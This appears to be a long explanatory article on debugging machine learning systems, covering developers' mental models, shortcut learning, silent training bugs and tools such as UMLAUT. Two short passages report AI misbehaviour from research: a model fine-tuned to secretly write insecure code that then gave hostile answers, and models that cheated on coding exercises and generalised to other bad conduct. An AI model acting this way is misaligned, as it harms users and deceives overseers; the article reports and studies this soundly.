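# Interfaces for Debugging Machine Learning Systems: Mental Models, Interpretability Tools and Actual Behaviour

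## Debugging a program that was learned

Debugging a machine learning system means finding out why it does something its developers did not want, and correcting it. The term and much of the practice come from ordinary programming, but a machine learning system gets its behaviour from examples. Nobody wrote down the rule it follows, so its developers have to work out the rule before they can correct it, and the expectations they start from are often wrong. Researchers and software companies have built many interfaces to help them, from programs that monitor a model during training to language models that describe another model's internal state in words.

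### What training produces

Most of these systems are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected processing units. Training sets the strength of each connection, a number called a weight. The network processes an example, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the weights hold the patterns in the data that helped reduce the error. In an image model, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces without a programmer specifying either.

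The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input. An activation is the list of numbers a network produces at one layer while processing a particular input. For example, the same weights produce different activations for a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a lorry.

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict what text comes next by training on a very large amount of text. Its developers usually then refine it with reinforcement learning, in which a reward scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Users and developers steer the model with a prompt, the text it receives as input. An AI agent is such a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps by planning and using tools, such as a web browser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research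 agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. Someone debugging an agent may have to trace an unwanted result, such as a deleted file, back to a decision made many steps earlier.

### Faults that no line of code contains

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish failures from their causes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a bad part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years if nothing triggers it. For machine learning, it is enough to define a failure as unwanted behaviour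 that someone can observe, and a fault as whatever in the code, data, reward or prompt causes it.

In ordinary software, a developer can trace a failure back to the fault that caused it. Zeller's textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging* does this with a small program that should sort its inputs but, given 11 and 14, prints 0 and 11. Zeller first uses a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its variables, to confirm that the first stored value is zero. Zeller then tests whether the data are still correct when they reach the sorting function, and finds that the function receives three numbers (11, 14 and 0) instead of two. Pausing the program there and changing the count from 3 to 2 by hand produces the right output. The count comes from line 36, which passes a number that is one too large, and reducing that number by one removes the failure. Zeller uses the term "diagnosis"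 for a theory like this, which explains the failure and predicts that the fix will remove it.

That was easy because Zeller knew what the value should have been at every pause, and because the search ended at a line that a person had written and could rewrite. A neural network offers neither advantage. A developer can pause one halfway through an image and print several thousand activations, but no specification gives the correct value for each one. When the network's answer is wrong, its arithmetic is usually still correct.

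Algorithmic debugging, an older technique that Zeller describes, has much the same problem. The programmer tells a tool whether each intermediate result is correct, and the tool traces the incorrect ones to the defect. This works on small examples but does not scale, because nobody can look at four megabytes of compiled code and say whether they are correct. In a neural network, the intermediate results are this hard to judge from the first layer on.

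The fault may also lie outside the code. According to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), a deep learning system's decisions depend on the model's structure, the dataset, the underlying software framework and the hyperparameters, besides the source code. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the size of each weight adjustment. The fault can also be in the reward or the prompt. It can even be in the specification, since Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that described the wrong thing.

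Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, examined 100 closed issues from four open-source projects: two libraries for building models, a tool for managing them and an early agent, AutoGPT. Of the 64 issues that concerned AI components, 28 (44%) needed changes outside the production code, whereas 83% of the issues with no AI component needed only code changes. The 44% somewhat overstates how much AI systems differ from other software, because 17 of the 28 changes were to software versions or to build and runtime settings, which cause problems in every kind of software. Only 11 involved prompts, data or hyperparameters. But half the sample came from general-purpose libraries, whose maintainers mostly fix code that other people use to train models, so it probably undercounts the data faults that a team encounters in its own model.

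The same study shows why fixes are hard to confirm. Training involves chance, such as in the random starting weights, so two runs of identical code can produce models that behave differently. In one issue, the developers could not tell whether a patch had improved a model's accuracy, because repeated runs gave different results. The usual remedy is to run everything several times and compare the results statistically, which takes far more computation than rerunning a sorting program.

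### Mental models and Norman's two gulfs

Zeller remarks that when a program fails, the programmer's abstraction of it has failed too. Psychologists call that abstraction a mental model. *Reasoning about possibilities* traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in the 1940s that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time to anticipate events. In the 1983 book *Mental Models*, Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory of reasoning, in which people construct a model whose structure mirrors the situation it represents and draw their conclusions from it. Johnson-Laird's models are temporary and held in working memory. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, contrasts them with the longer-lived beliefs people hold about how a device or process works. Debugging mostly concerns these longer-lived beliefs, which give a developer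 an internal picture of how the system works and are used to predict what it will do.

A mental model can be wrong and still work for years. Gentner describes a study of home heating in which some people thought the thermostat worked like a valve, so that a higher setting would make the furnace work harder. In most houses the furnace runs at one rate until the air reaches the set temperature. But the house does get warm when they turn the dial up, so they have little reason to doubt their theory. A wrong model had worse consequences at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators correctly read that the pressure in the cooling water was high, but they wrongly concluded that there was too much water and pumped a large amount out. The level was in fact dangerously low, and the pressure came from water turning to steam.

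In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the design researcher Donald Norman found that people's mental models of everyday devices were incomplete and unstable. People forgot details, confused similar machines and had little ability to "run" a model in their heads. Experienced users of pocket calculators pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that didn't need clearing. Norman thought this fairly sensible, since one simple rule covered every calculator they owned. But there is evidence that a better model helps when something breaks. Gentner cites experiments in which people who knew how a simulated device worked diagnosed its malfunctions better than people who had learned only the steps for operating it.

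Norman also distinguished a user's mental model from the conceptual model, an accurate and complete account that engineers or teachers supply. A confused calculator user can look up such an account. Engineers can give one for a trained network's training procedure and layer layout, but generally not for its learned behaviour, so they are in much the same position as the network's users.

Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, described two gaps that any user has to cross. The gulf of execution runs from what a person wants to the controls the system offers. The gulf of evaluation runs from what the system displays to an understanding of whether the person got what they wanted. Norman's own refrigerator had both. Its two controls were labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", but they interacted, probably because a single cooling unit served both compartments. The instructions said to wait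 24 hours after each adjustment, and by the time the temperature settled, the user could hardly remember what they had changed.

A developer of a learned system faces the same problems as the user of that refrigerator, at greater expense. In the gulf of execution, the developer might want the system to stop using an irrelevant detail, but the controls are a dataset, a reward, a prompt and some hyperparameters, none of which has a setting for that. In the gulf of evaluation, the system returns an error rate or a grid of activations, which someone has to translate into a statement about behaviour. Feedback is also slow, since pre-training a large model takes weeks or months. Debugging interfaces are meant to narrow one of these gulfs, and most address evaluation.

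### The debugging cycle

Zeller's loop of hypothesis, prediction and experiment still applies to learned systems, but finding out where to look takes up more of it. It helps to split the loop into six steps: expect, observe, locate, explain, change and check.

In a hypothetical example, a team trains an image classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 10,000 images from two hospitals. The first hospital treats sicker patients, so 4,000 of its 5,000 images show pneumonia, and its scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. The second hospital's scanner leaves no mark, and 500 of its 5,000 images show pneumonia. A classifier that answered "pneumonia" only when the mark was present would be right on 4,000 images from the first hospital and 4,500 from the second, or 85% of the total, without using any information about the lungs. In this simplified example, the classifier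 learns exactly this rule. Researchers call this a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

The team expects the classifier to respond to cloudy patches in the lungs, and therefore to perform about as well at any hospital. Then it tests the classifier at a third hospital, where the scanner leaves no mark and 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The classifier labels every patient healthy. Its accuracy is 80%, only five points lower than before, so a team that tracked only accuracy might not worry. But the classifier misses all 200 pneumonia cases, whereas it detected 4,000 of 4,500 in the original data.

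To locate the problem, the team has to narrow down which inputs go wrong and which part of the system is responsible. When the team sorts the old images by hospital, it finds that all the errors at the first hospital are false alarms and all the errors at the second are missed cases. It then inspects the training code and the labels and finds nothing wrong with either. That leaves some difference between the hospitals, which could be the mark, the contrast of the images, the way patients stand or something else.

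An explanation has to specify one of these possibilities and lead to a prediction that the others do not. If the mark is responsible, erasing it from a sick patient's image should flip the answer to "healthy", and pasting it onto a healthy patient's image should do the reverse. If the contrast is responsible, neither edit should have much effect. This test is like changing the count from 3 to 2 in the sorting program. The hard part was thinking of the mark, and tools that highlight regions of an image or read a model's activations exist largely to suggest such hypotheses.

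The team could now crop the corners off every image, collect data in which the mark and the disease no longer go together, or alter the training objective to penalise any use of the corner. Any of these might remove the failure, so it is a matter of judgement whether the fault lay in the image preparation, the data or the objective. The definition of a fault allows for this judgement with the words "adjudged or hypothesized". *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* similarly criticises earlier tests of automatic repair tools for overlooking that one fault can have several correct patches.

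Sick patients still come mostly from the first hospital, so a classifier trained on cropped images may rely on contrast instead of the mark. Besides rerunning the failing images, the team should repeat the edits, train several times with different random starts, and test on patients from a hospital it has not used before. Accuracy on the original two hospitals may fall, because the mark was a helpful clue there.

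### Interpretability and its test

At the start, the team lacked interpretability. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) gives the usual definition, which is that interpretability arises when a person's mental model of how a system will behave agrees with how it actually behaves. The paper also reports, from interviews with 22 practitioners, that colleagues have to reconcile their mental models with one another. The definition makes interpretability depend on the person as much as on the system. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of explicit yes-or-no questions, but one with thousands of branches can be too large for anyone to follow.

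If interpretability is agreement between a mental model and behaviour, one can test it by asking the person to predict what the model will do. Simulatability measures how well someone, given an explanation or a tool, can predict the model's output. The result depends heavily on the inputs chosen. A developer who wrongly believes that the X-ray classifier examines the lungs will predict "pneumonia" for every sick patient and "healthy" for everyone else. These predictions match the classifier's answers on 85% of the original images. When the mark is erased from images of the first hospital's sick patients, none of the predictions match. Researchers call the ability to predict outputs on edited inputs counterfactual simulatability. This version of simulatability can distinguish a correct mental model from one that only happens to predict well on the original inputs.

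## Why developers mispredict what a model does

It is possible to put a number on how far a developer's expectations differ from a model's behaviour. Let m(x) be the developer's prediction for an input x, f(x) what the system actually does with it, and p(x) the proportion of all inputs that are x. Let d(x) equal 1 when m(x) and f(x) differ, and 0 when they match. Then, summing over all inputs,

gap = Σ p(x) · d(x)

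This is the share of inputs on which the developer is wrong about the model, weighted by how often each input occurs.

Suppose a developer predicts only whether the model will be right, and expects it to be right every time, but it fails on 2% of common inputs and 40% of rare ones. If rare inputs make up 10% of the traffic, the developer's prediction is wrong on 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 5.8%, of inputs. If they grow to half of the traffic, it is wrong on 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 21%, although the model and the developer's beliefs haven't changed. Even at 10% of traffic, rare inputs contribute 4 of the 5.8 percentage points, so a developer who tests mostly on common inputs will miss most of the failures.

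Telling this developer that rare inputs fail 40% of the time would not reduce the gap, because "right" is still the better prediction for any particular rare input. The developer needs to know which rare inputs fail. Suppose half of them are photographs taken at night, and the model fails on 80% of those and on none of the others. A developer who predicts failure for every night photograph is wrong about only 10% of rare inputs. If rare inputs make up half of the traffic, the gap drops from 21% to 6%. A tool can therefore narrow the gap considerably without changing the model, if it gives the developer a description of the failures that also fits inputs nobody has tried yet.

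The formula doesn't measure whether people know why an output will happen. Block and Ragan (2020), in *Micro-entries*, a review of ways to measure mental models, point out that someone can predict an output correctly without knowing this, and they suggest also asking people about their confidence and reasons. The formula also counts harmless and dangerous surprises equally, and it needs a value for p(x), which is a guess for next year's users.

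### Causes in the system

The pneumonia classifier that relied on a scanner's mark had learned a shortcut. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut works there too. *Examining Difficulties Software Developers Encounter in the Adoption of Statistical Machine Learning* (Patel, Fogarty and colleagues, 2008) drew on interviews with researchers who had built software using machine learning. One had believed for several months that a model for classifying forum posts worked well, because it scored highly on standard tests, and so had seen no reason to check the data. When the researcher finally did, they found that spam had flooded the forum during the event the model was supposed to recognise, and that the model had picked up on the spam. Its performance dropped when the spam-related features were removed.

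The training data also may not determine which rule a model learns, a problem researchers call underspecification. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies saw the same data and differed only in the random elements of training. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on sentences that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A developer who had carefully studied one copy could have badly mispredicted how another would handle these sentences, and the standard test would not have revealed the difference.

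Learned components are also hard to change in isolation. *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019), a study of teams at Microsoft, reported that models can become "entangled", so that developers cannot treat them as separate modules, and that improving one part can make the whole system worse. For example, if a speech recogniser often writes "two" for "too", a translation model trained on its transcripts may learn to compensate. Fixing the recogniser would then cause new errors in the translations, although nobody had changed the translation model. One engineer told Hong and colleagues that they had asked a data scientist to check a model's parameters before installing it, and the data scientist had replied that last time's would do. When something went wrong, the engineer could not tell whether the model or the surrounding software was responsible,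 and called sorting this out "the grueling part".

Even a clear improvement to a model can widen the gap between what its developer expects and what it does. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 100 inputs and its developer knows exactly which ones, so the gap is zero. A new version fails on only 10 inputs, but the old version handled all 10 correctly. Until the developer learns this, they will wrongly expect failure on 20 inputs and success on 10. The gap is now 30%, although the new version makes half as many mistakes.

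Some mispredictions come from chance. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, a developer who predicts a correct answer will be wrong in one run out of ten, however well they understand the model. A few tests often won't reveal this, since the chance of three correct answers in a row is 0.9³, or 73%. It makes more sense to predict how often the model will be correct than to predict a single output. A developer who expects nine correct answers in ten has the right mental model for that question, even though some individual answers will still surprise them.

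Finally, training can change behaviour far outside the area it was meant for. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. The resulting model also gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a selected set of such questions, while the original model never did. The hostile answers did not appear in a comparison run that used the same code but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class. A developer might expect the training to affect only the model's coding, and would miss the hostile answers by testing only that.

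### How people generalise from a few examples

Nobody can try every input, so developers test some and generalise to the rest. How well this works depends partly on whether the failures follow a pattern that a person can learn. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game in which workers inspected items on an assembly line with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for declining one. Someone who accepted everything would break even on average, since 0.8 × 4 equals 0.2 × 16, so to make money, workers had to learn when the AI failed.

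The researchers varied the error boundary, their term for the description that separates the inputs an AI gets wrong from those it gets right. A boundary could be simple, with failures on one easily described type of object, or take several conditions to state. It could also vary in consistency, meaning how reliably the AI failed on the objects it described. Workers did better with simple and consistent boundaries, and worse when the objects had more features. This suggests that a team choosing between two equally accurate models should prefer the one whose mistakes are easier to describe, and perhaps even accept slightly lower accuracy to get it. But the game was an easy setting for learning, because the objects had only a few visible features and workers found out after each round whether the AI had been right. Developers of language models usually have neither advantage.

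In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise about language models. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such responses. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

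For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were fairly regular. The researchers trained BERT to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it could tell them apart about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that knew only whether the first answer was correct. In BERT's predictions, wrong answers have more influence than right ones, with an average chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People lose confidence in a model's ability to answer hard questions when it fails an easy one, but a correct answer to an easy question does little to raise that confidence.

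Language models often have a different pattern of abilities from people, so a correct answer to one question is a less reliable guide to how a model will do on a related one than it would be for a person. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar a household would spend. People who saw this became more confident that it could do a piece of plain arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which football player was in which position in one puzzle, then failed an almost identical puzzle.

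People's expectations matter more when they determine how people use the model. In the gap formula, p(x) then depends on m(x), because people send the model the questions they believe it can answer. As a result, a more capable model can perform worse for the same user. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do all basic arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who correctly concludes that the first model is only good for arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions and get no wrong answers. If the same user concludes that the second is good at mathematics generally and sends it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

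To test whether something like this happens with real models, the study compared people's estimated beliefs with the actual answers of eight models, which are now several generations old. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and it gives wrong answers more weight as the stakes rise. For a user who relies on a model whenever they are at least 50% sure of it, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca had the worst, 0.466. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379. The study concludes that larger models can give people false confidence and lead them to overuse the models when the stakes are high.

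That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the numbers support. At the 99% level, the score is almost entirely the average doubt people had about questions the model got wrong. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, which means that people would have given each of them a little over a 60% chance on the questions it failed. These small differences rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs that BERT estimated. The score also adjusts for how many wrong answers each model gives, so it does not show that GPT-4 would cause more harm in total. GPT-4 would probably still make fewer mistakes on a fixed set of questions. The results do support the claim that its failures were no easier to foresee than those of much weaker models. However, the participants were members of the public judging an unnamed model, and developers who use a model every day may predict its failures better.

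There is some evidence that expertise is not enough to predict what a model does. Before Betley and colleagues published their results on insecure code, they surveyed experts. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the survey showed the result to be highly unexpected. The experts gave their views before they could know the outcome, so their answers were not distorted by hindsight. But the team had come across the effect by accident and presumably ran the survey because it seemed strange. A survey about one surprising result shows an important gap in experts' mental models, but it can't establish how often experts are wrong about models in general.

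People may also not notice how thin their mental model is. Block and Ragan cite the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a theory seems complete until someone tries to write it down and finds gaps. A developer who has never had to write down a prediction may therefore be more confident than they should be. Developers also use their own judgement to decide what counts as a fault, but practitioners told Hong and colleagues that when a model and a person disagree, it is not always obvious which is right. One consultant called clients' false beliefs about their own business "superstition" and tried to identify them before building anything. Another interviewee's team forced its models to obey common-sense rules, for instance that better grades should never count against an applicant. Sometimes such a rule made the model much less accurate, which might mean that the expectation was wrong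 or that there was something odd in the data. The interviewee said that the team had no good tools for finding out which.

### Program, text predictor or character

Developers also rely on a general picture of what a language model is, and the most familiar picture is an ordinary program. They then expect the model to follow instructions exactly, to treat two prompts with the same meaning in the same way, and to change only the behaviour that an edit targets. These expectations are right for the code around the model, such as the code that runs its tool calls or blocks access to certain files, but they are often wrong for the model itself. For example, a sentence added to a prompt to fix one kind of answer can also change other answers, which a developer who thinks of the prompt as a program may not recheck.

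Developers can also reason from how a model was trained. It learned to predict text, so it should do better at a task when the correct answer is a likely piece of writing, though this would make little sense for an ordinary program. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Embers of Autoregression*. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher, in which the same procedure works for every message. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. Newer models are far more capable, so these figures are out of date, but it is still useful to look for errors where the right answer is unusual. Thinking of a model as a text predictor is less helpful for behaviour that comes from later training. For example, chatbots are usually not rude, even though much of the text on the internet is. Reinforcement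 learning also rewards a model for completing tasks, and a developer can't predict how an agent will approach a task from knowing which words are common.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out a third picture in *The persona selection model* (2026). A model learning to predict text has to learn to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. According to this account, later training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant", and users mostly interact with that character. To predict what the model will do in a new situation, a developer should ask what such a character would do. To predict the effect of a training example, they should ask what sort of character would behave as the example shows.

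This picture can explain the insecure-code experiment. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a stranger's program is probably malicious, so training on these examples makes a malicious character more likely, and that character would also give hostile answers on other subjects. Someone who writes the same code for a security class is just being helpful. Neither of the other pictures obviously leads to this difference. But the explanation came after the result, and it is easier to explain a known result than to predict a new one. Work on models that learned to cheat in coding exercises provides better support. Anthropic's researchers found that the cheating spread to other bad behaviour, but much less when the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, as one would expect if the model were learning what sort of character it is playing.

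Picturing a model as a character is a poor guide to its abilities. A person who can do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus, and someone who solves one puzzle about football positions can solve the next. The people surveyed by Vafa and colleagues generalised about models in roughly this way, and it led them to wrong predictions. Anthropic also leaves open how much of a model's behaviour comes from the Assistant character and how much from something in the network that the character does not capture. The pictures therefore suit different questions. A developer might think of a program when deciding which files an agent can open, a text predictor when choosing unusual test cases, and a character when considering how new training data could affect the model's conduct. This advice rests mainly on how well each picture explains known results, since the experiments described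 here did not compare developers who used different pictures.

### From wrong expectations to trial and error

A developer who cannot predict what a change will do has to try it. Many people in the field therefore describe machine learning as trial and error, although Xin, Ma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they knew of no statistical evidence for this belief. The best evidence comes from smaller studies that followed what developers did.

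*Lowering the Barrier to Applying Machine Learning* (Patel, 2010), a summary of the research behind the forum-post case, describes a study in which ten graduate students each spent about five hours building a program to recognise handwritten digits. All of them could program and had taken machine learning classes. They collected examples, wrote code to extract useful features from the images, trained a model and tested it. Halfway through, they received 200 more digits from four people. The researchers tested the finished models on 2,000 digits from 20 people whose writing the participants had never seen.

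Every participant had overestimated their model's accuracy, by 11 percentage points on average. In the worst case, a participant measured 98.0% and stopped early because there seemed to be nothing left to improve, but the model scored 75.3% on the new digits. The main reason was that all ten had mixed the digits from different people together and split them at random, so the same person's handwriting could appear in both the training data and the test data. The correct method was to leave one writer out of the training data and test on that person's digits. One participant had begun to do this, but switched to random splitting because the software made it easier.

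Wrong expectations also led people to work on the wrong part of the system. One participant spent nearly all of the first two hours on the code for extracting features and made little progress. The model improved noticeably when the extra digits arrived, with no significant change to the features or the learning algorithm, because the problem had been too little variety in the data. Another participant kept moving between the data, the features, the algorithm and the tests, and ended up with one of the two most accurate models. The developers who had talked to Patel and colleagues about their own projects described similar problems over longer periods. One team tried many learning algorithms, with help from machine learning experts, before asking whether its features were any good. With new features, a simple algorithm was enough. Another researcher had a system that was 85% to 90% accurate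 in tests but worked badly for some users, and found out only after months of testing that a single person had supplied most of the training data.

In these cases people had hypotheses about the wrong component, and the feedback did not reveal the mistake, because a low score can come from bad data, bad features, a bad algorithm or a bad test. According to Patel, developers often had good intuitions about each of these but struggled to see how they affected accuracy together. This problem is more specific than a lack of skill. It suggests that interfaces should connect a wrong answer to the data and features behind it, so that developers have some basis for choosing what to try next.

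Later studies of professionals suggest that experience does not remove the problem. *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 interview study by Hill and colleagues, in which developers with various levels of expertise struggled to establish a repeatable process. The 22 practitioners who spoke to Hong and colleagues worked at 20 companies, some on models with millions of daily users. They usually examined a model by collecting cases where they knew what it should do and by looking for unusual inputs on which it might fail. Several wanted better tools for root cause analysis, which means tracing a failure back to the fault. The practitioners often compared models with different settings, features or data, but had no established method for doing so. One data engineer said that rerunning a model on two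 years of past data could take several days, so even a simple check of an idea was slow.

In *Sensemaking Practices in the Everyday Work of AI/ML Software Engineering*, Wolf and Paine (2020) draw on several years of observing projects at a large technology company. They describe making sense of the algorithms and their surroundings as part of developers' everyday work. This is compatible with the interview evidence, and long-term observation relies less than interviews do on what people remember and choose to mention.

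*Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), based on interviews with 27 professional software developers, describes troubleshooting as a state of confusion that demands a lot of attention and working memory, and argues that long periods of it lead to mental fatigue. The interviews concerned software in general, so they cannot show that learned systems are more tiring to debug. But a developer who waits several days for the result of each experiment has to remember the competing explanations in the meantime or write them down. In the digit study, four of the ten participants recorded the settings they had tried and the accuracy they got, and three of those four produced the three most accurate models. With so few participants, keeping records may simply be a sign of a careful worker. The records were also incomplete. One log kept on paper listed algorithms and scores but not which data or features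 had produced them, so its owner could not have repeated the experiments without remembering the rest.

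## Finding faults in the training program

Some surprises in a model's behaviour come from ordinary mistakes in its training code. This code is usually a loop. For each batch of examples, it calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. A component called the optimizer then changes the weights. Because all of this is arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, many mistakes still produce arrays of the right size, so the program does not crash.

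Suppose a developer replaces a network's last layer after creating the optimizer. The optimizer still holds the old layer's weights and never updates the new ones. The other layers keep learning and partly compensate, so the loss falls, the program runs to the end, and the developer gets a model that is less accurate than it should be. Nobody knows in advance how accurate the model should be, so the developer may attribute a low score to a hard problem.

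Developers mostly watch the loss curve, which can look healthy even when the training program has a bug. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that affected Hugging Face's 2022 training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 graphics processors (GPUs). The software split most layers across several GPUs but kept a full copy of some small layers on each. The bug was in the step that limits very large gradients, and it caused copies of these small layers that should have stayed identical to diverge. The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the team noticed the problem only after ten days, while investigating a different error. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

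### Where the faults are

Jiang and colleagues also collected 88 silent errors whose causes developers had already established.

| Location of the fault | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own code | 32% | The loop never clears the gradients from earlier batches, so they add up |
| Training framework | 32% | The BLOOM bug |
| Mathematical operations | 12% | A matrix multiplication returns inaccurate results |
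| Hardware and drivers | 12% | A faulty device corrupts memory |
| Compiler | 8% | Outdated compiled code keeps running, and the model stops learning |
| Other | 4% | |

These shares probably understate mistakes in developers' own code. Seventy of the 88 errors came from issue reports for software libraries, which people file about faults in the library itself. A developer who forgets to clear the gradients is more likely to fix the mistake without reporting it, or never to notice it.

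Research on debugging covers some kinds of fault much better than others. *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* (Nguyen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared 96 research papers with an existing catalogue of faults drawn from GitHub issues and interviews with practitioners. The papers dealt with 48% of the fault types, but the types they left out made up 52.6% of the GitHub issues and 70.3% of the faults that practitioners mentioned. Researchers had concentrated on the network's structure, the hyperparameters and the loss function, and had done little on data processing and the misuse of library functions. The survey included only papers from leading conferences and journals, so it would have missed tools that companies built for themselves.

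Hardware faults can look just like mistakes in the code. According to *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of GPUs that miscalculate without reporting an error, a GPU can pass general stress tests and still fail on particular training data. The study's diagnosis system therefore reruns the original job with the data that triggered the failure. ByteDance has used the system to deal with 40 such incidents.

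### UMLAUT: expert rules beside the curves

Experienced developers know many rules of thumb for tracing a symptom to its cause. UMLAUT, a tool from 2021, turns ten of them into automatic checks for people with less experience. *Exploratory and Explanatory Tools for ML Application Development* (Schoop, 2022) explains how it works. The developer adds three lines to a program that uses Keras, a library for building neural networks. UMLAUT can then read the network's layers and settings, its latest inputs and outputs, and the loss and accuracy after each epoch (one full pass through the training data). It also reads the source code so it can point to a suspect line.

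Four of the rules concern data. UMLAUT warns users if input values fall outside the range from −1 to 1, if the loss or the inputs contain undefined values, or if image dimensions seem to be in the wrong order. It also warns them if accuracy on the validation data, which are examples held back from training, is higher than on the training data, or is above 95% after the third epoch. Either result could mean that validation examples have leaked into the training data.

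Three rules concern the network's structure. One looks for layers with no activation function between them, a nonlinear step without which two layers are mathematically equivalent to one. Another looks for a missing softmax, the step that turns outputs into probabilities, and a third for a redundant activation function at the end. The remaining rules concern training settings. They cover a learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) outside the usual range, a dropout rate of 50% or more, and overfitting. Dropout randomly switches off part of the network during training, and overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that the model does worse on new ones. If L is the training loss, V the validation loss and t the epoch, UMLAUT reports possible overfitting when

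V(t) > V(t−1) and L(t) ≤ L(t−1)

A single noisy epoch can trigger this rule. Some symptoms also have more than one possible cause. When the loss becomes undefined, for example, UMLAUT checks whether the inputs contain undefined values and, separately, whether the learning rate is too high.

The warnings appear on a web page below plots of the loss and accuracy, with a timeline of the epochs in which each warning occurred. Clicking on a warning highlights the relevant part of the curves. Each warning has a severity level, an explanation and details from the program, such as the names of layers that lack an activation function. Many also suggest code to copy, and some link to the suspect line in the editor. In Norman's terms, the explanation helps the developer bridge the gulf of evaluation, and the suggested code helps bridge the gulf of execution.

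Schoop tested UMLAUT with 15 people, nearly all graduate students, who knew some machine learning but were not experts. They spent up to 15 minutes on each of two short image-classification programs, one with UMLAUT and one without. Each program ran without errors but contained three planted bugs, such as a learning rate of −1,000 instead of 0.001. With UMLAUT, participants found an average of 2.8 bugs and fixed 2.5, compared with 1.8 found and 1.5 fixed without it.

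This is probably close to the best UMLAUT can do, because each of the six planted bugs matched one of its ten rules. The study shows that people can act on correct warnings, but not how often the rules cover the faults in real projects. One participant also worried about relying on the tool, and said that without it they had felt they had to read the whole program.

### Inspecting everything, or learning what is normal

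A fixed list of rules cannot help with a fault that nobody anticipated. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) instead records the data from training experiments and makes all of it easy to explore. Developers can compare several models, follow a graph of how successive versions differ, or select a single layer or neuron and display what it has learned with one click. This could reveal, for instance, that a layer stopped responding to its inputs after a particular change. But the developer has to decide where to look and what counts as abnormal, and a beginner may not know either. Spinner and colleagues evaluated the tool through three real-world use cases and a study of its usability and usefulness with deep learning developers and data analysts.

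TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang and colleagues, learns what is normal from working training programs, such as a library's official examples. It logs their calls to library functions and the changes to the model and optimizer, along with details such as the step number and the GPU involved. From these logs it proposes five kinds of rules. A rule can require that two values be equal, that one event happen during another, that certain calls occur in a fixed order, that a function's arguments stay the same or always differ, or that a function's output meet a constraint.

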